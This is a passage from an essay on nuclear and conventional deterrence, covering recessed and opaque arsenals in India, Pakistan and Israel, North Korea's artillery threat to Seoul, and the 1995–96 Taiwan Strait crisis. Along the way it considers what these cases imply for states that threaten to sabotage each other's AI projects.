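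An attack that misses some chips may be useless, but it is dangerous to the attacker only if the victim has other means of retaliation, such as nuclear weapons, conventional forces, cyberattacks or trade restrictions. China was in a similar position in 1969, when the prospect of fighting its army probably did more to protect its nuclear facilities than its few bombs did. An attacker's doubts about finding every chip matter less for deterrence than its doubts about whether the victim would retaliate by those other means for damage to its data centers.

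## Hidden or unassembled capability: India and Pakistan before 1998, and Israel

China tested its bombs openly, so its rivals knew it had some. India, Pakistan and Israel each left that in doubt for years, using two methods that are easy to confuse. Opacity means keeping a nuclear capability undeclared while others believe it exists. Recessed deterrence, also called non-weaponized deterrence, relies on weapons that a country could assemble quickly but has not assembled or deployed.

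Israel practices opacity, meaning that it does not officially declare a nuclear arsenal. In Johnson and Lewis's collection *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the American defense scholar Robert Joseph wrote that Israel was thought to have a large and sophisticated stockpile, while India and Pakistan could assemble fairly crude weapons at short notice. Until 1998, India and Pakistan also did not officially declare arsenals, and neither seems to have kept one ready to use.

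### How unassembled weapons were supposed to deter

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called the test peaceful, and did not then build an arsenal. The strategist K. Subrahmanyam thought India should keep its weapons unassembled and off alert but be able to deploy them when necessary. Jasjit Singh, a retired air force officer, wanted them "politically available at any given time, but militarily 'recessed'". *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture* (Ghoshal, 2016) includes both descriptions. It uses "recessed" only for finished warheads stored apart from their missiles and aircraft, and "non-weaponized" for a program that stops before finishing a warhead.

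Before 1998, outsiders could not be sure whether Pakistan had assembled bombs or only the capability to assemble them. According to Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), the CIA believed that neither India nor Pakistan kept assembled bombs. But Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, said in 1992 that her country had assembled some without her knowledge. Her former army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, replied that she had known all about the program.

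Recessed deterrence works only if an attacker believes that enough parts would survive, that the victim could assemble them, and that its leaders would then use them. Retaliation can be slow, because losing Delhi or Karachi a week after starting a war would be about as bad as losing it within the hour. The delay also makes an accidental or panicked launch less likely, and Singh thought it would act as a firebreak in a crisis.

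The American analyst George Perkovich proposed in 1993 that India and Pakistan turn this habit into a formal agreement. He saw it as more realistic than asking them to give up their nuclear programs, which India in particular would refuse to do while other countries kept theirs, and safer than helping them manage deployed arsenals. Under the plan in his chapter in Johnson and Lewis, inspectors would check that neither side had deployed ballistic missiles or modified aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, because missiles and aircraft are hard to hide. The two governments would also agree on how far preparations could go, ideally stopping short of finished cores, the nuclear explosives at the center of the weapons. Perkovich admitted that cores are small enough to hide, so inspections would create only some risk of catching a cheater. He thought this was tolerable because the other side would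 still have the materials to build its own weapons.

The arrangement's main purpose was to add time between each step from a crisis to a launch. Perkovich therefore considered ballistic missiles the greatest danger to it, because they could destroy the other side's components with little warning, before they could be assembled.

Ghoshal argues that separate storage also makes an arsenal harder to destroy, because an attacker may have to choose between the warheads and the missiles. But separation can make it less likely that a usable weapon survives. If a warhead and its aircraft are in different places, and each independently has an 80% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that both survive is only 64%. The owner then has to bring them together during a war. An attacker who knows where all the warheads are can ignore the aircraft. Separation protects a force only if it makes the parts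 much harder to find, so a recessed deterrent depends even more on secrecy than a deployed one does.

### Brasstacks, 1986–87

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion and moved its armored reserves toward the Indian state of Punjab. India sent reinforcements. In early February the two governments agreed to start pulling back.

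In late January, at the height of the crisis, A. Q. Khan, the scientist in charge of Pakistan's uranium enrichment, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. The interview may not have served as a threat during the crisis, because it wasn't published until March 1, when the crisis was mostly over, although Indian officials may have heard about it earlier. It is also unclear whether Pakistan could have carried out a threat. Beg later wrote that the country reached full nuclear capability in 1987, possibly after the crisis.

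Brasstacks is therefore poor evidence that recessed deterrence works. It does show that a conventional exercise could bring the two countries close to war while one of them was about to acquire a bomb.

### The 1990 crisis

An uprising against Indian rule began in Kashmir in 1989, and India accused Pakistan of supporting it. By the spring of 1990, both countries had troops in threatening positions. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1993 that Pakistan had deployed its main tank units along the border and secretly put its nuclear arsenal on alert, and that the Bush administration believed nuclear war was imminent. In May 1990, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad and New Delhi. Tension eased over the next few weeks.

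The political scientist Devin Hagerty rejected Hersh's account in the article *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*. Hagerty thought a conventional war had been possible, but in a later book, *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation*, found little evidence that either side had prepared a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Hagerty believed recessed deterrence had worked in 1990 because both governments were more careful, knowing that a war could become nuclear.

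The article supported this with a broader claim that no leader of a nuclear state had ever launched a pre-emptive first strike where nuclear retaliation was possible. It counted only two preventive attacks on nuclear facilities: Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and the air war against Iraq in 1991. Neither attacker had to fear nuclear retaliation. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) lists more, including attacks by Iran and Iraq on each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s. None of the countries attacked on that list had nuclear weapons either, so the pattern holds. But it rests on few cases, and governments can have other reasons not to attack, as the superpowers did with China.

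The Indian evidence fits poorly with Hagerty's argument. During the crisis, India's army chief dismissed the talk from Pakistan as bluff and bluster. Subrahmanyam wrote a few years later that Indian leaders had not seriously worried about a nuclear exchange, and that Pakistan's claims to have the bomb had drawn little reaction in India. He expected Pakistan to avoid another war because it had already lost three. He also noted that the two countries had been at peace for 23 years, their longest peace since independence. Going by Beg's date, Pakistan lacked full nuclear capability for about 16 of those years, so something else must have kept the peace for most of that time.

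But officials have reasons to sound calm, and Indian leaders might have been more cautious in private than Subrahmanyam suggested. India did not attack Pakistan in 1990, even though it believed Pakistan was arming the rebels. The risk of nuclear retaliation probably made that decision easier, but there is no good evidence that India would have attacked without that risk.

Pakistan's capability also did not deter everything India worried about, or make Pakistan more restrained. In 1980 the American scholar Stephen Cohen reported that some Pakistanis thought a bomb would protect Pakistan if it reopened the Kashmir dispute. The later uprising in Kashmir had local causes, but Pakistan's support for it fits that prediction better than the simple claim that nuclear capability keeps the peace.

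### Getting Washington to intervene

Some accounts credit American diplomacy with ending the 1990 crisis. According to Hersh, Gates told Pakistan's leaders that Pakistan lost to India in every scenario the United States had war-gamed. In others, both governments already wanted a way out, and Gates only supplied one. Even if Gates's visit was decisive, he may have gone because of Pakistan's nuclear program.

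The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks this was the purpose of Pakistan's posture, which he calls "catalytic". A weaker state tries to frighten a powerful friend into intervening on its behalf by hinting that it might have to prepare nuclear weapons. The threat is aimed at the friend at least as much as at the enemy. Subrahmanyam had described something similar from the Indian side, accusing Pakistan of raising fears of nuclear escalation so that other countries would press India to settle the Kashmir dispute on Pakistani terms.

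If Narang is right, the deterrent could have worked even if Indian generals thought Pakistan was bluffing, as long as American officials did not. But it would have depended on the United States caring enough to get involved. In the late 1980s Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and each year it certified that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Beg later mocked these certifications. In October 1990, with the Soviet army gone from Afghanistan, the Bush administration stopped certifying and cut off military aid.

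Narang also found that catalytic postures had a poor record of deterring conventional attacks. American diplomacy still remained important in South Asia. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, examine five nuclear crises that ended with the United States mediating.

### The 1998 tests

Perkovich had warned that a nuclear test by either country would push the other to respond. He had also noted that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) wanted India to assemble and deploy nuclear weapons. The BJP took office in March 1998. India tested nuclear weapons in May, and Pakistan followed later that month.

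The 1998 tests made it public that both countries had nuclear weapons, but India kept its warheads and missiles apart. Ghoshal credits this separation with leaving time for de-escalation in the 1999 Kargil conflict, when Indian and Pakistani troops fought in Kashmir. Pakistan had never accepted India's offer of a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it came to rely on threats of early use.

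India's practice is now changing, partly because of its submarines. As Ghoshal points out, a crew can hardly attach warheads to missiles on patrol, so a submarine must leave port with its weapons assembled to be of much use. According to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026), this year's SIPRI estimate is the first to indicate that India has deployed any warheads.

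### The agreement not to attack nuclear facilities

Before Pakistan had a bomb, it protected its nuclear program by threatening to attack India's nuclear facilities. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plants, perhaps with Israeli help. Mehmood recounts that in 1983 the head of Pakistan's nuclear program, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Pakistan needed only aircraft to carry out this threat, because the facilities were next to one of India's largest cities.

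The leaders of India and Pakistan publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they signed a formal agreement on December 31, 1988. The text, available from the Stanley Center, covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any site that stores significant quantities of radioactive material. Each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities every January 1. The agreement includes no inspections. Pakistan had asked for regular contacts to help carry it out, but India refused because it suspected that these would lead to inspections.

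Mehmood argues that the agreement calmed fears of an attack and let the two militaries spend less on defending the listed sites, without making either side dangerously vulnerable. He disagrees with critics who call it symbolic and with those who fear that the lists would help an attacker plan a surprise strike. The lists give locations, and a large reactor is hard to hide anyway. But since nobody checks the lists, either country could leave out a secret facility.

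The agreement faced its hardest test in 2025. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, ThePrint reported. In the fighting that followed in May, Indian strikes hit an airbase at Sargodha, about 10 kilometers from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear weapons or materials underground. Rumors spread that India had hit the hills too, but an Indian air marshal denied it on May 12, according to The Wire. Three days later, The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) carried a statement from the International Atomic Energy Agency that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation.

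The question came up again in August 2026, when India's former defense chief, Anil Chauhan, suggested that a stray Indian weapon might have hit one of the hills. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026) explains that India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, to look for radars around Sargodha. They could fly for about two hours before they had to come down somewhere. Pakistan rejected Chauhan's account and said that nothing sensitive was damaged. The agreement bans only actions "aimed at" damaging a facility, so an accident would not break it even if Chauhan was right.

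The two governments exchanged lists on January 1, 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counted it as the 35th exchange in a row. The agreement seems to have held, as far as public evidence shows. But it did not protect the bases with probable nuclear missions that India hit in May 2025, because it does not cover bases that store no nuclear material.

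### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel officially says it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but hardly anyone takes this to mean it has none. The ambiguity spares the United States a public argument with an ally, and it puts less pressure on Israel's neighbors to build their own bombs.

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, reports that Israel had nuclear weapons had been circulating for years. The weapons did not deter the war, but they may have limited it, since both attackers concentrated on land that Israel had captured in 1967 and did not try to conquer Israel itself. Egypt also had a conventional military reason to limit its advance, because its army was in danger beyond the cover of its air-defense missiles. Some writers believe that Israel readied its nuclear forces early in the war to push the United States into sending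 arms, which would be another case of Narang's catalytic posture. Historians still dispute this, and the United States had other reasons to help, since the Soviet Union was already resupplying Egypt and Syria.

In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, despite having good reason to think Israel could destroy Baghdad. All carried conventional warheads, although Iraq had chemical weapons. Fear of Israel's nuclear weapons might explain that restraint, but the United States had also threatened Iraq with severe consequences, and Iraq may have doubted that its chemical warheads would work. Israel did not retaliate, largely because the United States asked it not to.

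Iran has since gone further, launching more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and nearly 200 ballistic missiles that October. It fired several hundred more in June 2025, after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program and military. Israel's nuclear arsenal did not prevent any of these attacks. Iran could reasonably assume that Israel would not use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that its air defenses could mostly stop.

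These cases fit the view that opacity deters only threats to a country's survival. They don't prove it, because none of these attackers clearly had both the ability and the wish to destroy Israel at the time. They also don't show that declaring the weapons would have worked better, and testing theirs openly did not keep India and Pakistan from fighting at Kargil a year later.

### Hidden AI projects

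Hiding an AI project does not protect a government in the way that hiding nuclear weapons does. A rival that suspects Israel has nuclear weapons has to worry about what they could do to its cities if it attacks. But a country cannot retaliate with an unfinished AI project, and a rival that suspects it of secretly building superintelligence has to worry about the consequences of waiting.

Iran's nuclear program, the example that Hendrycks and Khoja use, is a closer comparison than Israel's arsenal. Iran had uranium enriched close to weapons grade and much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb, but no bomb. This capability gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack in June 2025 and did not deter them. The results of such attacks can also be hard to judge. *US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites heighten safety fears* (Kasraie, 2025) reported that the extent of the damage was still unclear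 a month later.

Secrecy could still protect an AI project by making it hard to find. But when both sides expect to be able to see and sabotage each other's work, secrecy can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) develops this objection to MAIM. A state that underestimates its rival's progress may find out too late to act, while one that overestimates it may start a needless conflict. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

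Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms and better use of training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far fewer resources than its American competitors. Progress could also come faster than spies can report it, and from any of a dozen or more labs. Spying is also provocative, because the access a government needs to check on a rival's models may let it steal them. Each side may then fear that the other is about to attack on bad information, which gives it a reason to attack first.

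Hendrycks and Khoja accept that all of this makes conflict more likely, but reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments would still spy on one another's projects and be tempted to sabotage them. MAIM would at least add warnings, gradual escalation and agreed ways of checking what the other side is doing. They also note that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet other states seem unwilling to test the threshold.

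They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see, but this only partly answers Arnold. A threat of sabotage deters a government from racing only if the government expects to be left alone when it doesn't race. If its rival cannot tell whether it is racing, holding back offers little protection, and the government might as well race in secret. Uncertainty about whether someone has crossed the red line is a bigger problem than vagueness about where the line is. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious, but a data center that switches from serving customers to automated AI research may look much the same from outside.

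This is also why recessed deterrence is hard to copy for AI. Perkovich's inspectors could have looked for missiles and modified aircraft, which take time to prepare. A lab that already had the chips and a capable model could start automated research without moving anything. Exchanging lists of data center locations, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear facilities, would not help much either. Each government would learn where the other's computers were, which satellites can often show already, but not what they were being used for.

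Finding that out would require monitoring inside the data centers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its test case an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Monitoring of this kind was hard to agree on in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, partly because inspections could both expose cheating and serve as cover for spying. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley adds that monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a lead to last. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country that is behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to accept it.

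## Other hostages: Seoul and the 2017 debate over a limited strike on North Korea

A country with few or unproven nuclear weapons can still deter an attack on them if it can hurt the attacker in some other way. Pakistan did so in 1983 by threatening nuclear plants beside Mumbai. North Korea has relied for decades on its ability to shell Seoul, whose northern districts are about 30 kilometers from the border.

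Carrying out such a threat would start a war that North Korea would lose and its government would probably not survive. The threat is therefore most believable as a response to an attack that the government expects to destroy it anyway. In 2017 some American officials thought a strike could be small enough that North Korea would not risk a war by carrying out the threat.

Seoul's exposure to artillery seems to have protected North Korea when it had few, if any, nuclear weapons. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex. 19FortyFive's *North Korean Conventional Artillery and Rocket Weapons* (2020) cites an unnamed former member of Clinton's National Security Council, who recalled that the United States held back simply because it knew that artillery would hit Seoul. That is one official's recollection,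 and there was also a diplomatic way out of the crisis. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and returned with the outline of a deal.

### The guns that can reach Seoul

North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but most of them can't reach Seoul. *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) describes the two types that can. (Daryl Press also took part in the nuclear primacy debate.) The Koksan is a large gun that fires about two rounds every five minutes and has a range of up to 40 kilometers with ordinary shells and 60 with rocket-assisted ones. The other is a truck-mounted launcher that fires 12 or 22 rockets within two minutes and then takes a long time to reload.

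North Korea has about 432 of these guns and 432 of these launchers. Anderson and Press assume that 70% are near the border, that two-thirds of those are north of Seoul, and that 80% of those work, which leaves about 162 guns and 162 launchers. Many operate from known sites. Some of these sites have shelters cut into hillsides, where crews can roll a weapon out, fire it and roll it back in.

### Why the casualty estimates disagree

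Published estimates of how many people these weapons could kill range from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand. Cavazos (2012), in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, a study for the Nautilus Institute, compared a volley at military bases with one at Seoul. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 report, *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge*, gave the most widely quoted range. Barnett (2020), in *North Korean Conventional Artillery*, a report for the RAND Corporation, examined five hypothetical attacks meant to terrorize civilians.

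| Estimate | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cavazos, military targets | One surprise volley | About 2,900 casualties, mainly soldiers |
| Cavazos, city | One surprise volley | About 30,000 casualties |
| Congressional Research Service | First days of a conventional war | 30,000 to 300,000 dead |
| Barnett, long-range weapons | 14,000 rounds in an hour | Up to 130,000 dead and wounded |
| Barnett, nearly all artillery | 385,000 rounds in an hour | 205,600 dead and wounded |
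| Anderson and Press | Attack on Seoul during a crisis | About 2,600 dead |

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "casualties," which includes the wounded. In RAND's 14,000-round attack, at most about 10,700 of the 130,000 casualties are deaths. International Business Times nevertheless reported that North Korea could kill up to 200,000 people in an hour. It also said all 385,000 rounds would land on Seoul, although most of the 5,700 weapons in that scenario can reach only places closer to the border.

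The congressional figures have a weaker basis than the others. Lawrence (2017), in *The CRS Casualty Estimates*, checked the footnotes and found news reports, a military website and the Nautilus Institute's report series, but no sign of independent analysis. Since Cavazos's study appeared in that series, the low end of 30,000 may be his number. The range also came with a claim that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. Even if all 432 long-range launchers were in position and each fired 22 rockets at once, they would fire 9,504 rockets and then have to reload.

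The largest technical disagreement is about how many people each shell kills. The expected number is

$$D = p\,\pi r^2 \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the population density and $p$ is the share of people within radius $r$ who die. Anderson and Press use a density of 31,862 people per square kilometer, about twice Seoul's average. The table applies that density to each study's assumption about lethality.

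| Assumption | Deaths per exploding shell |
|---|---|
| Everyone within 12 meters dies (Cavazos) | 14.4 |
| 10% of people within 10 meters die (Anderson and Press) | 1.0 |
| 10% within 6.5 to 7.5 meters die (implied by RAND's figures) | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Anderson and Press also studied eight past bombardments of cities, including the Blitz and the siege of Sarajevo, and found radii of 3 to 5.7 meters. Their own assumption is therefore pessimistic, and it roughly reproduces their main result. If 162 launchers fire an average of 17 rockets each and a quarter are duds, about 2,070 rockets explode and kill about the same number of people. In their model, more than 2,000 of the 2,600 deaths occur in the first few minutes.

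After that, the number of casualties depends on how quickly people take shelter and how quickly the guns stop. Anderson and Press estimate that a third of the population would be protected within ten minutes and two-thirds within twenty. They expect guided South Korean and American rockets to start destroying the known artillery sites after about ten minutes. Cavazos assumed that North Korea would lose only 1% of its artillery per hour, so more than half of it would remain after two days.

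The low estimate has limits too. If shells are lethal over a radius 50% larger than Anderson and Press assume, deaths more than double, to about 5,800. They also count only deaths in Seoul from conventional artillery, although North Korea has ballistic missiles and probably chemical weapons. But their estimate is transparent, and it is hard to reach 300,000 deaths without assuming other weapons or a much longer war.

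American officials did not have this estimate in 2017, when much higher ones circulated widely. That August, Steve Bannon, then President Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until someone could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first half hour. Exaggerated estimates may have given North Korea some of its protection, much as China's missiles impressed foreigners before China's own leaders trusted them.

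### The argument for a "bloody nose"

North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. It had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry, but by some estimates it would solve that problem by 2018. H. R. McMaster, the US national security adviser, spoke of preventive war and said that time was running out. According to WHDH's *US war would be horrific but NKorea nukes unimaginable*, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a war would be "absolutely horrific" but called it unimaginable to let Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, have nuclear missiles that could threaten the United States.

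The fullest public account of what advocates of a limited "bloody nose" strike expected comes from an opponent, Victor Cha, a Georgetown professor whom Trump had chosen as ambassador to South Korea. In *Giving North Korea a ‘bloody nose’ carries a huge risk to Americans*, Cha (2018) wrote that they hoped the shock would convince Kim of American resolve and bring him to negotiate over his weapons, and that they could control the fighting if he retaliated. According to Cha, some added that if people had to die, it was better that they die "over there" than "over here".

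Cha replied that a strike would only delay a program buried in unknown places, and that the advocates contradicted themselves. If nothing short of a strike could deter Kim, Cha saw no reason to think a strike would deter him from hitting back. And if Kim was too irrational to deter, he couldn't be expected to read American signals correctly during a war.

Advocates of a strike could answer that Kim might have been building missiles because he didn't believe American threats, and that he could still rationally decide not to start a war that would destroy him. But if fear of destruction would stop Kim from retaliating after a strike, it should also stop him from firing a nuclear missile at the United States without being attacked first, which undermines the case for a strike. Advocates would then have to rely on other dangers, such as North Korea selling weapons or using them to intimidate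 its neighbors, and Cha thought a strike would make the danger of weapons sales worse.

Three former CIA analysts, Pak, Terry and Klingner, thought that Kim would probably retaliate for a limited strike to preserve his image of strength. In *Ex-CIA analysts explain why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire*, they suggested that he might attack American bases in South Korea, which would force the United States to respond.

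Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, added to the doubts in a letter to two members of Congress. He wrote that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every part of the nuclear program "with complete certainty", according to the BBC's *Joint Chiefs say invasion 'only way' to totally disarm N Korea*. He warned that North Korea might use nuclear weapons while American troops were trying to reach the underground sites. He refused to estimate casualties because they would depend on the weapons used, how much warning people had, and how well the allies could fire back, according to Global News' *U.S. would have to invade North Korea to destroy its nuclear program*.

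Dumont's letter implies that Kim would still have had nuclear weapons after a limited strike, and the strike would have given him a new reason to think he might need them. This does not directly refute the bloody-nose idea, since nobody expected a limited strike to destroy them all.

It remains unclear how close the administration came to ordering a strike. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said Trump had denied such plans in a private call, according to *Why North Korea Hawk Couldn't Find Home* (2018). The administration dropped Cha as its candidate in January 2018, reportedly because of his objections, even though South Korea had approved him. By February, when South Korea hosted the Winter Olympics, Pak and colleagues noticed officials playing the idea down. In March, with the debate over a strike still unresolved, Trump agreed to meet Kim, and they met in Singapore in June.

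### How much of the restraint was due to Seoul

Bannon's remark is direct evidence that Seoul mattered to at least one senior official. Dunford's remark shows that another official accepted that a war would be horrific but still did not rule one out. But the danger to Seoul was one of several reasons for restraint in 2017, and their effects are hard to separate.

Gaps in intelligence were probably enough to rule out a disarming strike, whatever the danger to Seoul. They were less of an obstacle to a symbolic attack on a few known missile sites, where the main problem was how North Korea would respond. Its artillery, its nuclear weapons and China were all reasons not to attack.

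Pak and colleagues put North Korea's stockpile at up to 60 nuclear weapons, with missiles that could easily reach Tokyo. The United States had a reason to attack soon, before North Korea's new long-range missiles worked reliably, but there was some risk that one already did. The Congressional Research Service quoted an August 2017 editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party tabloid, which said that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first, but would intervene if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the North Korean government. By that standard, a limited strike might not have led China to intervene, but many of the missile sites were in mountains near the Chinese border.

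The 1994 crisis is a clearer test of whether the threat to Seoul deterred the United States, because North Korea then had no long-range missiles and at most one or two nuclear bombs. Its artillery could already hit Seoul, and the United States didn't attack. The artillery may therefore have given North Korea the time it needed to build a nuclear arsenal. By 2017, the artillery was one deterrent among several.

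Artillery matters even less now that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and has tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch with less preparation. A 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons first. The law also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, so even a small raid near a command post could trigger one.

Anderson and Press worry that the weakness of North Korea's artillery makes a crisis more dangerous. A first strike by the allies might cut deaths in Seoul from about 2,600 to 700, which would tempt them to launch one. If North Korea lost its guns within an hour or so, its leaders might feel they had only nuclear threats left.

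### When the hostage belongs to an ally

The United States would decide whether to launch a "bloody nose" strike on North Korea, but people in South Korea were the most likely to die in any war that followed. South Korean President Moon Jae-in said repeatedly that Trump could not strike without his approval. *Withdrawal of US envoy candidate* (2018) called this "a statement of hope more than of fact".

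The two governments also had different things to gain. North Korea could already hit Seoul with shells and shorter-range missiles, so destroying its intercontinental missiles would have done little for South Korean safety. Suppose a strike had a 25% chance of provoking an attack that killed 30,000 people in Seoul, an expected loss of 7,500 lives. Suppose it also cut the chance of a later nuclear attack that would kill a million Americans by one percentage point, an expected saving of 10,000 lives. An American president who counted all lives equally would see a small net gain, and one who gave Korean lives half the weight would see a larger one. For the South Korean president, the strike would mean an expected loss of 7,500 lives with little gain in safety.

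A threat against an ally's city therefore deters only as much as the protector cares about the ally. The United States had practical reasons to care, including 28,500 troops in South Korea and an alliance that might not survive a war started over Seoul's objections. In arguing with people who preferred a war "over there", Cha shrewdly relied most on the 230,000 Americans living in South Korea, whom he compared to the population of Pittsburgh or Cincinnati.

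Evacuating those Americans would have made a strike easier to consider, but it would also have warned North Korea. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Communication gap*, citing the Financial Times, the administration dropped Cha after he reacted skeptically when asked whether he was ready to manage such an evacuation.

### What an exposed AI power could threaten

A government whose AI project is easy to sabotage could try the same approach by threatening something its rival values. China, which has less computing power than the United States and would take longer to replace any it lost, could threaten several such things.

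Taiwan's chip factories are the closest match to Seoul. The American AI industry depends on them, but they are within easy range of Chinese missiles and don't belong to the United States. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project and China retaliated against Taiwan, the Taiwanese would suffer first for a decision they had no part in.

But destroying the factories would hurt China much more than shelling Seoul would hurt North Korea's own industry. China uses Taiwanese chips too, including most of the Nvidia chips smuggled into the country, and it wants to govern the island. The attack could also bring war with the United States. Like any late attack on chip supply, it might do little to slow an American project that was months from completion. The threat would then have to deter the United States through the damage to the wider economy. Such a threat would be hard to believe as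 a response to a corrupted training run, though more plausible after missile strikes on Chinese data centers.

Supply chains are easier to use in a limited way. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Within weeks Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its technology restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So China gained something from the threat, with little immediate harm to itself. The harm is greater in the longer term, because each use gives buyers a reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere.

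China could also threaten commercial computing, the data centers that run banks, hospitals and shops. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that a determined attacker can hit American companies' sites abroad, and a cyberattack could reach those at home. The damage would also hurt Chinese exporters and Chinese companies that rent foreign computers. As a side effect, American rules that cut off this rental leave China with less to lose from attacking the American cloud.

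The United States has a similar problem with its own threats. If it became the more exposed side, it could threaten to cut off China's access to advanced chips, but it has already cut off much of that access. A hostage deters only while it is unharmed, and China has less reason to hold back because it has less access left to lose.

Governments can also protect the hostage. South Korea did this with shelters and guided rockets, and the United States is trying to by bringing chip production home. If the United States succeeds, China will be less able to punish sabotage economically and may rely more on military threats, much as Anderson and Press fear North Korea would if it lost its guns.

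## Comparing stakes with strength: the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis

Strategists disagree about whether the balance of resolve (which side cares more and will run more risk) can outweigh a large difference in nuclear strength. In 1995 and 1996, China tried to change American policy on Taiwan through military threats. A Chinese official reportedly told an American visitor that the United States would not risk Los Angeles for the island. Despite these threats, the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

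### From a visa to two carrier groups

China has long threatened to use force if Taiwan, which has governed itself since 1949, declares independence. The United States has official relations only with Beijing, but it sells weapons to Taiwan and opposes any attempt to take it by force. In May 1995 President Clinton decided to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, his alma mater. The decision broke with more than twenty years of American practice. Only weeks earlier, the US secretary of state had told China's foreign minister that a visit would be inconsistent with American policy, but Clinton gave in to near-unanimous votes in Congress. According to *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross, 2000), Chinese leaders saw the visa as part of a trend, since the United States had sold Taiwan 150 fighter planes in 1992 and had begun to treat Taiwan's diplomats with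 more ceremony in 1994.

In July 1995 China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea about 100 miles from Taiwan. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, cite a declassified intelligence report that the Chinese military had offered its leaders at least one more aggressive option. The military knew it had little chance of winning a war over Taiwan, and missiles were among the few threats it could use at short notice. It held more exercises in the following months, including one just before Taiwan's legislative elections in December, in which Lee's party barely kept its majority.

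The United States said little about any of this, partly because officials thought the visa had helped cause the trouble. According to Ross, Chinese leaders took the silence to mean Washington had not understood how much they cared. They planned something more provocative for March 1996, when Taiwan was to hold its first democratic presidential election.

On March 8 three Chinese missiles landed in the sea near Taiwan's two main ports. One target zone was barely twenty miles from the port of Keelung. China fired a fourth missile on March 13 and assembled about 150,000 troops across the strait. Nearly all American intelligence analysts thought this was a show of force. A Chinese vice foreign minister assured officials in Washington that China would not attack, but they were unsure whether to believe him.

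Clinton sent two carrier battle groups. Defense Secretary William Perry had first suggested sending one through the Taiwan Strait, but other officials thought that too provocative. The *Independence* went to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* sailed from the Persian Gulf under orders not to hurry and got only as far as the Philippines. Ross reports that Chinese leaders noticed its slow pace. Lee won the election with 54% of the vote, the exercises ended, and the two militaries never exchanged fire.

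### The remark about Los Angeles

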